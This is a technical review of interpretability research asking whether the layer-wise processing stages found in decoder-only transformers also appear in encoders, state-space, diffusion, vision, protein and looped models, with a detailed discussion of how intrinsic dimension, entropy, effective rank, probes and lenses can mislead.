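# Do depth-wise processing stages hold beyond decoder-only transformers?

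## The stages found in decoder-only transformers, and the models used to test them

Stages of inference are contiguous ranges of layers in a neural network that each do one recognisable kind of work. The idea comes from research on decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. In these models, the early layers join fragments of words, the middle layers build abstract features of the text, and the last layers narrow down a prediction of what comes next. Nearly all the models in that research share one architecture and one training task, so it is hard to tell what causes this order. Researchers have therefore looked for it in networks that read text in both directions, networks that process images or proteins, and networks that run the same layers several times.

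### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each transformer layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. In a decoder-only transformer, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it, which is called the autoregressive objective.

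A layer does not replace the vector it receives but adds something to it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Layer $\ell$ takes in the vectors $x_\ell$ and adds the result of its computation, $f_\ell(x_\ell)$, to them. After $L$ layers, the result is the embedding plus every layer's contribution, $x_L = x_0 + \sum_\ell f_\ell(x_\ell)$. The running vector for each token is called its residual stream. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for each vocabulary entry, and another function turns the scores into probabilities.

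The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so the unembedding matrix can also be applied to the vectors at intermediate layers. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the total number of layers.

### Four stages

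In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed four successive stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They based these stages on 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran most of their measurements on a million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text.

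Detokenization is needed because a tokenizer may cut a word like "shenanigans" into several pieces that mean little alone, and the model has to reassemble the word before it can use it. Attention in the early layers falls mostly on the few tokens just before the current one, and becomes less local with depth. To find the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that join the pieces, Lad and colleagues compared 16-token sequences ending in a four-token word with control sequences that did not. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, one head in layer 2 carried information from the earlier pieces of the word to its last piece, which attended most strongly to the first piece. The control sequences lacked this pattern.

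Causal evidence also supports this stage. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which components change the result. They traced English detokenization in Llama2-7B to a two-step process at layer 1, and found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The number of layers this process took varied with how a model represents word order. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which builds relative position into the attention computation, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

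To study the feature engineering stage, Lad and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off one layer's vectors. The probes tested whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Across model families and sizes, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The middle layers therefore hold a word's meaning in an easily readable form, although the logit lens still gave very uncertain next-token predictions there. Probing alone cannot show whether later layers use this information.

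In the prediction ensembling stage, which starts at about the midpoint, the logit lens's predictions grow steadily more confident and closer to the model's final prediction. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's effect on every vocabulary entry. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and barely change the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and are densest at roughly 85% of depth. "Ensembling" refers to the neurons acting together. Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction.

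In roughly the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become less common, but the output keeps converging. Suppression neurons outnumber them there, and the MLPs' contributions to the stream grow larger in all 16 models. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the removal of leftover features that would blur the prediction, so they call the stage residual sharpening. They tested the idea by running each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model lowered the entropy (uncertainty) of the final prediction more than repeating an earlier block did. This shows that late layers narrow the distribution, but not that suppression neurons cause the narrowing. "Late sharpening" is a more neutral name for the narrowing, and it suits models in which nobody has counted suppression neurons.

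The boundaries between stages are loose. Lad and colleagues allow that several stages may share a layer and that individual tokens may be processed differently. For example, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers suffice to predict function words such as "the", while content words and recalled facts need later layers. It also complicates the description of the early layers by showing that the logit lens already ranks frequent tokens highly there, as statistical guesses that later layers mostly overturn. The four stages are best understood as an average over many tokens.

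### Deleting and swapping layers

The four-stage proposal came from experiments in which Lad and colleagues altered the layers of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted one layer at a time, passing the residual stream unchanged to the next layer, and separately swapped each pair of adjacent layers, without retraining the models. They then compared each altered model's output with the original's, using the share of positions at which both ranked the same token first and the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

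The models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy after a layer was deleted or two were swapped. This range apparently excludes the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in all eight models. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping two of them did less than deleting one. The order of some neighbouring layers therefore seems to matter little.

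Lad and colleagues attribute the first layer's difference to its role as an extension of the embedding. They regard it this way because it converts raw token vectors into the form that all later layers received during training. Without it, the rest of the network gets unfamiliar input and loses information about the current token. The output supports this reading, since the damaged models became very uncertain instead of repeatedly predicting one constant token. The argument overstates the case by describing the first layer as a function of the current token alone, because attention in that layer can already reach earlier tokens, but the explanation works without that premise.

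Sharpening is still under way in the last layers, and no later layer can correct a mistake. The evidence is less uniform here. In some models, swapping the last two layers did as much damage as removing the first layer, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

Tolerance to losing a middle layer shows some redundancy at that depth but not what the layer was doing, so it is limited evidence for stages. Lad and colleagues therefore also compared the layers' representations. Neighbouring layers formed blocks with similar representations, as one would expect if each block did one kind of work. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, they also compared what a layer writes to the stream before and after a swap. The pattern changed markedly about halfway up the model, near the proposed border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling.

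### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Other work reaches a related picture through geometry. The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions in which the set varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two. Similarly, a language model's vectors may have thousands of components but an intrinsic dimension in the tens.

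In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of five decoder-only models: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each had 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 components. The researchers used 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and kept only the last token's vector, since only that one can draw on the whole sequence. In four models, intrinsic dimension rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. OPT is the only one of the five with absolute position embeddings, which Busigin and Pinter associate with slower detokenization, but five models are too few to establish a connection between these embeddings and the later peak.

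Cheng and colleagues call the peak an abstraction phase because of what probes could read from the vectors there. Probes became worse at recovering superficial facts, such as sentence length, as the peak began or shortly before. Probes for word order and semantic coherence, and classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, reached or approached their best accuracy within the peak. Representations at the peak were also similar across models, in that sequences close together in one model tended to be close together in another.

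Two controls show that the peak reflects something learned. The peak was absent from untrained models and grew during Pythia's training. When the researchers shuffled the input tokens, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. An earlier peak was also associated with better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and the model's average surprisal on the text). This correlation was computed from 15 combinations of model and text collection, so it effectively rests on five models.

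A larger study, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), examined 28 open-weight transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on grammar, news topics, sentiment, school and university subjects, and cause and effect. The researchers recorded the vector from which each model produced the letter of its answer. They gave the Pythia models arithmetic and year-comparison tasks instead, and used their saved checkpoints to follow them through training.

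On the multiple-choice questions, intrinsic dimension rose, peaked at mid-depth and fell again, but mainly in the MLPs' outputs, which each layer adds to the residual stream. The residual stream itself changed more smoothly. The peak appeared only where a model clearly beat the baseline accuracy. Joshi and colleagues also applied the logit lens and found that accuracy tended to jump just after the peak, which suggests that the model compresses its representation shortly before it settles on an answer. They call this relationship correlational. The arithmetic results support that caution, because in the larger Pythia models accuracy began to rise after a low point in the residual stream's intrinsic dimension rather than a peak.

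Other measurements confirm that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers, but the depth of the peak varies. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a maximum of about 19 to 22 in all six models it covers, although their vectors range from 768 to 2,048 components. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the peak lies in the middle-to-deep layers, later than in most of the models that Cheng and colleagues measured, and is already visible early in training. The curve is less regular near the output, where Cheng and colleagues saw a second, usually smaller peak. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a much larger late expansion in Mistral-7B, from 25 dimensions at layer 25 to more than 80 at layers 30 to 32. Any comparison with other kinds of network has to allow for this variation among decoder-only transformers. It also has to distinguish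 intrinsic dimension from entropy, because the entropy of token representations can drop at mid-depth (a "compression valley") where intrinsic dimension rises.

### The other kinds of model

Encoders and diffusion language models are trained on a different task from decoder-only transformers. An encoder such as BERT learns to restore hidden tokens in a text from the context on both sides, which is called the masked objective. Its representations are usually used for search or classification. A diffusion language model also learns to restore hidden tokens, but the share of hidden tokens varies during training from almost none to almost all. It generates text by starting from a fully masked sequence and filling it in over repeated passes.

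State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, usually keep next-token training and drop attention. They store information about earlier tokens in a recurrent state of fixed size, which they update at every token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) gives an early indication that Mamba's layers specialise. The paper's influence score for each layer was on average 11 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third in a 130-million-parameter model, and about 7 times higher in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The score does not show which layers assemble words or sharpen predictions. Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent or state-space layers in one stack.

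Mixture-of-experts models and looped transformers change how a network uses its layers. A mixture-of-experts model usually replaces a layer's single MLP with many parallel subnetworks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router's choices show which subnetworks receive each token at each depth. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times in one forward pass, so the same weights may have to work at several depths.

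Vision and protein transformers process data other than text. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Some are trained to name the object in the image, others to restore hidden patches or to produce matching representations for two views of the same image. Protein models take chains of amino acids as input, typically with one amino acid per token. Many are trained to predict masked amino acids, and some to predict the next one.

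| Model type | Usual training objective | Direction of context | Input unit | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only transformer | Predict the next token | Earlier tokens only | Word or word piece | Next word piece |
| Encoder | Restore hidden tokens | Both sides | Word piece, some hidden | Hidden word piece |
| State-space model | Predict the next token | Earlier tokens, through a fixed-size state | Word piece | Next word piece |
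| Hybrid model | Predict the next token | Earlier tokens only | Word piece | Next word piece |
| Diffusion language model | Restore tokens at varying degrees of masking | Usually both sides | Word piece, few to all hidden | Hidden word pieces, often several per pass |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Predict the next token | Earlier tokens only | Word piece | Next word piece |
| Vision transformer | Classify images, restore patches or match views | Usually the whole image | Image patch | Label, patch or feature vector |
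| Protein model | Restore hidden amino acids or predict the next one | Both sides, or earlier only | Usually one amino acid | Hidden or next amino acid |
| Looped transformer | Predict the next token | Earlier tokens only | Word piece | Next word piece |

### Three explanations for the order

The stages may come from next-token training. A decoder-only transformer has to turn the vector for each word into a prediction of the next word, so it must first interpret what it has read and then shift to predicting what follows. If this is the cause, state-space models and hybrids should go through the same stages as transformers, because they learn the same task. An encoder should differ, especially in its last layers. Some late sharpening in an encoder would not refute the explanation, since an encoder also has to choose from a vocabulary at each masked position. A better test would keep the architecture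 fixed and change only the training objective.

The residual architecture is another possible cause of the stages. Lad and colleagues partly attribute the tolerance for deleted layers to it, because the output is a sum of many contributions and training can build short parallel paths that can substitute for one another. If so, any network with a residual stream should have robust middle layers, whatever its task or data, and interfering with the stream should disturb the stages. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the looped model Huginn-0125 shows no recognisable stages. This model has a normalisation step that periodically shuts down massive activations, which are hidden values far larger than the rest. Looped models without that step follow ordinary transformers much more closely. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differ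 in other ways.

The order could also be a general property of deep networks, which would tend to discard surface detail first, then build features, and finally fit them to the required output. If so, networks trained on images and proteins should have similar depth profiles, and ideally so should networks without residual connections. Cheng and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues, report that intrinsic dimension in vision and protein transformers does peak early, then falls into a valley, and less consistently peaks again. But Valeriani and colleagues placed the semantic content in the valley, whereas Cheng and colleagues found it at the peak. Differences in method may account for part of the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, we can't assume that two networks with the same curve do the same work at the same depth.

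These explanations are hard to separate with the available models because all the types in the table normally have residual connections. A pattern common to all of them would fit the residual explanation and the general one equally well. Architecture alone cannot produce the intrinsic-dimension peak, since untrained transformers lack it, but it may shape what training produces.

The stages need not share a cause, so "the stages hold" is several claims. Detokenization requires input that arrives in fragments. A protein model that reads one amino acid at a time has no words to reassemble, even if its early layers combine neighbours in some other way. Late sharpening requires a distribution over possible outputs, and a vision transformer trained to match two views of a picture need not have one over any vocabulary. An abstraction peak requires neither fragmented input nor an output distribution.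 A network might also tolerate the loss of its middle layers without having such a peak, or have every stage in a different order. A stage that does transfer may also rely on a different mechanism. Mamba has no attention heads, so if it joins word pieces, it has to do so through its recurrent state or the short convolution before it.

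## How a depth profile is measured, and how it can mislead

A depth profile is the curve of one measurement across a model's layers. Researchers compare these curves to look for stages in networks other than decoder-only transformers. A difference between two curves may come from the models themselves, but also from the measurement formula, the input texts or the vectors that the software returned. Different measurements also detect different stages. Intrinsic dimension can reveal an abstraction peak but does not measure predictions, while late sharpening is visible only with methods that produce an output distribution.

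### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco et al., 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN). It needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. In a high-dimensional space, volume grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is usually barely farther away than the first, so the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ tends towards 1 as the dimension $d$ rises.

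The derivation assumes that the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. Under that assumption, the volume of the ball that reaches to $r_1$ and the volume of the shell between $r_1$ and $r_2$ follow the same exponential distribution. Dividing the second volume by the first gives $\mu^d - 1$, and the density cancels out. The share of points with a ratio below $\mu$ is then

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

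The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and about 1.04 in 20 dimensions. To estimate $d$, Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$ and take the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. They drop the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can tilt the line. On 2,500 points from a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, the estimate was 2.01 with or without this trimming. On a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, it was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 after trimming.

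The estimate also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues scattered points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With many more points, neighbours were so close together that the noise affected the distances between them, and the estimate rose. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) also stresses that the result can change with the number of points even when they all come from the same distribution. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours with an estimator called Gride, which lets researchers vary the scale directly.

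Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be too high or too low. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18 on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension, giving 18.7 for a one-dimensional sphere. At high dimensions TwoNN underestimates instead, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

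Schulte and Rügamer also question whether a rise in estimated dimension across layers can reflect a rise in true dimension. A Lipschitz function, which never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor, cannot raise the dimension of a set if dimension is defined as the limit at ever smaller distances. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, so the true dimension can only stay level or fall. Yet estimated profiles usually rise in the early layers, as Schulte and Rügamer found when they ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

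That conclusion is sound for the limit, but a profile can be informative without measuring the limit. A layer may stretch directions that barely varied before, until their variation is comparable to the typical distance between neighbours, and an estimate at that scale should then rise. The theorem is also less decisive for profiles that follow only the last token, because it covers the state of the whole sequence, and attention computes the last token's new vector from the vectors of all earlier tokens. If every prompt ended in a full stop, the last-token embeddings would be identical, but the first layer would still spread them apart.

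A peak in intrinsic dimension therefore supports the claim that representations vary in more directions at a particular scale, but its height is not a count of abstract features. Comparisons between models should use the same number of points and the same neighbourhoods. *Less is More* (2025) cautions against comparing its averages of local TwoNN estimates directly between architectures, because the estimates depend on the chosen sample and neighbourhood size.

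### Entropy and effective rank

Entropy measures use all the vectors at once. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row per token, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, the matrix of inner products between the rows. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use the matrix-based entropy

$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i q_i^{\alpha}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

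In the limit $\alpha \to 1$, which they normally use, this becomes the Shannon entropy $S_1 = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$. It is low when a few directions account for most of the spread. Its exponential, $\exp(S_1)$, is the number of equally important directions that would give the same entropy.

Skean and colleagues calculate entropy in two ways. For prompt entropy, the rows of $Z$ are the tokens of one text. A dip in prompt entropy at mid-depth is a compression valley. For dataset entropy, they average each text's tokens into one vector, so each row is a text. Prompt entropy shows whether a layer makes the tokens of a text more alike, and dataset entropy shows whether it keeps different texts distinct. A layer could do both, so one measure can fall while the other rises.

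Effective rank starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Z$ instead:

$$\mathrm{erank}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*. They divide it by its largest possible value, which is the smaller of the number of tokens and the width of the vectors.

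The eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$, so the two measures differ only by a squaring, but the effect can be large. Suppose a layer has singular values (10, 1, 1, 1). Their shares of the total are about (0.77, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08), which gives an effective rank of about 2.2 out of 4. The squares are (100, 1, 1, 1), with shares of about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and an effective rank of about 1.2. A researcher using singular values would conclude that the layer uses about half of the available directions, while one using eigenvalues would conclude that it has almost collapsed onto one.

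The measures can disagree about whether a model is compressing. If the next layer had singular values (5, 5, 0, 0), both formulas would give 2. Effective rank would fall from 2.2 to 2, while the version with squares would rise from 1.2 to 2.

Skean and colleagues relate the two measures in an appendix, but they get the inequality backwards. They define effective rank from normalised singular values, as above, and state that it is never larger than $\exp(S_1)$. In the example, however, effective rank is 2.2 and $\exp(S_1)$ is 1.2. The correct relation is $\exp(S_1) \le \mathrm{erank}(Z)$, because squaring the singular values increases the share of the largest ones and so lowers the entropy, unless all the non-zero values are equal. Their proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both sum to one, which is possible only if a single singular value is non-zero. The error does not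 affect their measured curves, which use matrix-based entropy directly.

Papers use the term "effective rank" for more than one formula. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) calculates it from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. This is a correct effective rank for the covariance matrix, but for the underlying representations it corresponds to the version that uses squared singular values.

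Two studies that used different formulas reached different results for the Pythia models. Skean and colleagues report a strong mid-depth dip in prompt entropy in the 410-million-parameter model. Hoang and colleagues find that effective rank rises in the early layers of the 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter models and stays above 90% of its peak through the last layer. The studies also used different texts and model sizes, so the formulas may explain only part of the disagreement.

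Neither measure is interchangeable with intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of one but may have an effective rank near 100. Entropy can also fall for reasons unrelated to abstraction, such as massive activations at a few tokens.

### Probes, lenses and similarity between layers

A linear probe predicts a label from one layer's vector:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)$$

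Researchers fit the matrix $W_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ on labelled examples, leaving the model unchanged, and then measure accuracy on new examples. Guessing succeeds more often with two labels than with eleven, so they may rescale accuracy $a$ by the chance level $c$, as $(a-c)/(1-c)$. They can also fit a control probe to shuffled labels to check that the original probe is not just memorising. If probes for word form peak in early layers and probes for meaning peak in later ones, this supports a claim about the order in which information becomes easy to read.

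Probe accuracy can be high even when effective rank is low, because a probe for $K$ labels uses at most $K-1$ independent directions. In the study by Hoang and colleagues, for example, a probe on one hybrid model's last layer identified the position of a requested item 90.8% of the time, although effective rank there was only about 12% of its peak in that model.

To follow predictions, researchers use the logit lens or a trained variant, the tuned lens. The tuned lens adds a linear map and an offset, which researchers train separately for each layer to reproduce the model's final distribution. With $N$ for the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ for its unembedding matrix, the two lenses are:

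$$\text{logit lens: } \mathrm{softmax}(W_U N(x_\ell)) \qquad \text{tuned lens: } \mathrm{softmax}(W_U N(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The entropy of the resulting distribution shows late sharpening, and its KL divergence from the final output measures how far the prediction still has to move. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to follow intermediate results in two-step tasks and found a consistent order of steps across the layers. However, a layer can give a poor logit-lens prediction even when it holds the answer, if it represents the answer in coordinates that the unembedding matrix does not fit. A later improvement would then reflect a change of coordinates. The tuned lens corrects for this with a fitted map, but that map may do some of the computation that the remaining layers would otherwise do.

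Similarity measures compare two layers directly. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' vectors for the same inputs, with each column's mean subtracted, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA equals 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and a change of overall size. A block of similar layers with a sharp edge suggests a border between stages, but neighbouring layers in a residual network share nearly all their earlier contributions, so high similarity between them is expected even without stages.

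Hoang and colleagues look at how the changes themselves vary. For each entry $u$ of the representation, they calculate how far a layer lies from the midpoint of its two neighbours, and divide the average by the overall spread across layers:

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\mathrm{loc}}}{V_{\mathrm{glob}}}, \qquad V_{\mathrm{loc}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \mathrm{mean} \, \big| u^{(\ell-1)} - 2u^{(\ell)} + u^{(\ell+1)} \big|$$

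$V_{\mathrm{glob}}$ is the average standard deviation of an entry across all layers. A ratio of zero means that every layer adds the same update.

| Measurement | Claim about stages it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-nearest-neighbour estimate | Representations vary in more directions at some depth | What those directions represent |
| Matrix-based entropy, effective rank | A layer concentrates or spreads out its vectors | Whether the layer discards information |
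| Linear probe | A property becomes easy to read at some depth | Whether the model uses it |
| Logit lens, tuned lens | The prediction forms or narrows at some depth | Which components cause the change |
| CKA, variation ratio | Layers form blocks, or the updates change at a border | What work each block does |

### Comparing different architectures

A fair comparison must measure the same quantity in every model. A transformer layer usually adds its contribution to the residual stream and returns the sum. A widely used implementation of Mamba returns a block's output and the residual as two separate vectors, which the next block adds together. A researcher who records only the first vector gets one block's contribution for Mamba but the sum of all contributions so far for the transformer. A single block's contribution and the sum can have quite different depth profiles even within one model,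 as Joshi and colleagues found for intrinsic dimension.

Layer numbers can also be misaligned. Hugging Face's software library, a common source of ready-made models, records Mamba's vectors after each block but Pythia's before each block. Comparing the two lists entry by entry therefore misaligns the models by one layer.

The last entry may also be a different kind of state from the others, because the library returns Pythia's last state after the final normalisation. Hoang and colleagues also include this step in the last point of their curves. Normalisation can change the effective rank substantially. Suppose four tokens have vectors at right angles to each other, with lengths 10, 1, 1 and 1, so that the singular values are also 10, 1, 1 and 1. A normalisation that gives every vector the same length makes all four singular values equal and raises the effective rank from 2.2 to 4. The curve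 would then show a late expansion that no attention or MLP layer had produced.

Relative depth can mislead when models have different numbers of layers. If joining word pieces took five layers in both a 12-layer and a 64-layer model, it would fill 42% of the first and 8% of the second, and the stage would seem to shrink although the process had not changed. This matters when comparing state-space models with transformers, since Mamba generally has twice as many layers as a Pythia transformer of similar size (48 against 24 at 1.4 billion parameters). A Mamba block has no separate MLP, so it is also unclear whether one block should count as one transformer layer.

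The variation ratio falls as the number of layers increases, in both state-space models and transformers. Hoang and colleagues report ratios of 0.244–0.263 for 24-layer state-space models, higher than the 0.205 of a 64-layer transformer. On average, state-space models score 0.208 and transformers 0.252, which suggests steadier processing in state-space models. They also score lower than transformers of equal depth, though at 64 layers the only transformer is far larger than the other models.

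Researchers also have to choose which tokens to use. In a decoder-only transformer or a state-space model, early tokens have little context, so averaging over tokens mixes vectors with different amounts of context. This doesn't happen in an encoder, where every token can draw on the whole text. Using only the last token, however, treats the final position as special, which it may not be in an encoder.

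### State tracking in five small architectures

A set of experiments on state tracking shows how much a profile depends on the task and on the method. The researcher trained Transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two older kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, with four layers each and vectors of 128 components. All five had residual connections. The tasks require a running record of the input, and its correct value at each position can be calculated exactly:

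- Parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- Permutation composition: how three items are arranged after a series of reorderings.
- Bracket depth: how many brackets are currently open, in sequences with two types of bracket.

Probes were then used to predict this value from each layer. The table gives their accuracy for three of the architectures, averaged over four training runs and rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

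| Task | Architecture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Permutation | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Permutation | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Permutation | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
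| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper describes a reversal between architectures, in which recurrent and state-space models make the answer readable late on Parity and permutations, while the Transformer makes it readable early on bracket depth. The training histories fit this description better than the final averages do. In the one run examined, Mamba's last layer learned Parity abruptly and the Transformer learned it gradually; on bracket depth, the Transformer was near perfect at the first checkpoint and Mamba improved layer by layer. In the table, the Transformer is ahead of Mamba on both Parity and bracket depth, and Mamba leads in the middle layers only on permutations. Changing the task makes a larger difference than changing the architecture.

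The first version of the paper made the reversal its main claim, but the revised version presents it only as an observation. The researcher predicted where three further tasks would fall, and none of these predictions held for both the Transformer and Mamba. The difference on bracket depth did appear in larger models. Without further training, bracket depth was most readable at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B and about halfway through Mamba-1.4B.

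Changing only the training target also changed the profile. The researcher trained networks on the same bracket sequences to predict either the type of the innermost open bracket or the number of open brackets, then used a probe to predict the bracket type from layer 3. In Transformers, the probe was right 96% of the time after training on type and 54% after training on the count, with chance at 50%. In Mamba, the figures were 80% and 50%. This supports the view that training shapes the order of processing, at least in small networks with such narrow tasks.

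The effect did not recur at 1.4 billion parameters. When the researcher compared Pythia and Mamba at the same accuracy on the task, there was no difference between them. An initial comparison had seemed to show one, but it used models that had reached different accuracies.

### Readable information and used information

The same experiments tested whether the networks needed what the probes could read. A common test removes the probe's direction, a unit vector $\hat{w}$, from each vector $h$:

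$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$$

A new probe, fitted after the removal, recovered the original accuracy in every case. Other directions still carried the information, so the size of the fall in accuracy could not show whether the model needed that information.

The researcher therefore repeated the procedure, removing one direction after another until no linear probe beat chance or the number of removals reached 100. On Parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% in the paper's main comparison, though the losses on Parity were larger in a separate control. Removing all the directions found by the repeated procedure reduced accuracy above chance by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Mamba on Parity was the exception, with an average loss of 46% and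 large differences between runs. In one run, the model still solved the task even though probe accuracy had fallen almost to chance.

Bracket depth was harder to test because removing 100 directions from a 128-component vector does damage even when the directions are chosen at random. When 32 directions were removed, the loss was 83% in the Transformer and 56–67% in the two Mamba architectures, compared with less than 4% for random directions.

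The layer where probes did best was not always the layer most sensitive to intervention. In a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned on bracket depth, probes did best at the last of 12 layers, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at the eighth. In Mamba-130M, probes did best at the last of 24 layers, but removal did the most damage at the twentieth, where the loss was 46%, compared with less than 1% at the last layer. These sweeps removed only one direction per layer, so they show how easily each layer is disturbed, not where the model needs the information. The losses also varied widely between runs. On Parity and permutations, both of Pythia's peaks were at the last layer, but the losses there were small.

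Which layer counts as the most readable can depend on how ties are broken. On bracket depth, the small networks scored 100% at two to four consecutive layers. In Mamba, two training runs selected the third layer, where removing a direction reduced performance by 12–14%, and two selected the fourth, where removing it had no effect. Averaging the runs would have made this difference look like random variation between models. The researcher instead chose the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best score.

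Experiments with other interventions also suggest that a probe's ability to read a variable is weak evidence that the model uses it. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. Xun then added the probe's direction to the model's vectors to see whether the answer would change. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than expected from random directions. Xun deliberately used a simple intervention at one layer, so the variable may still affect the output along other directions.

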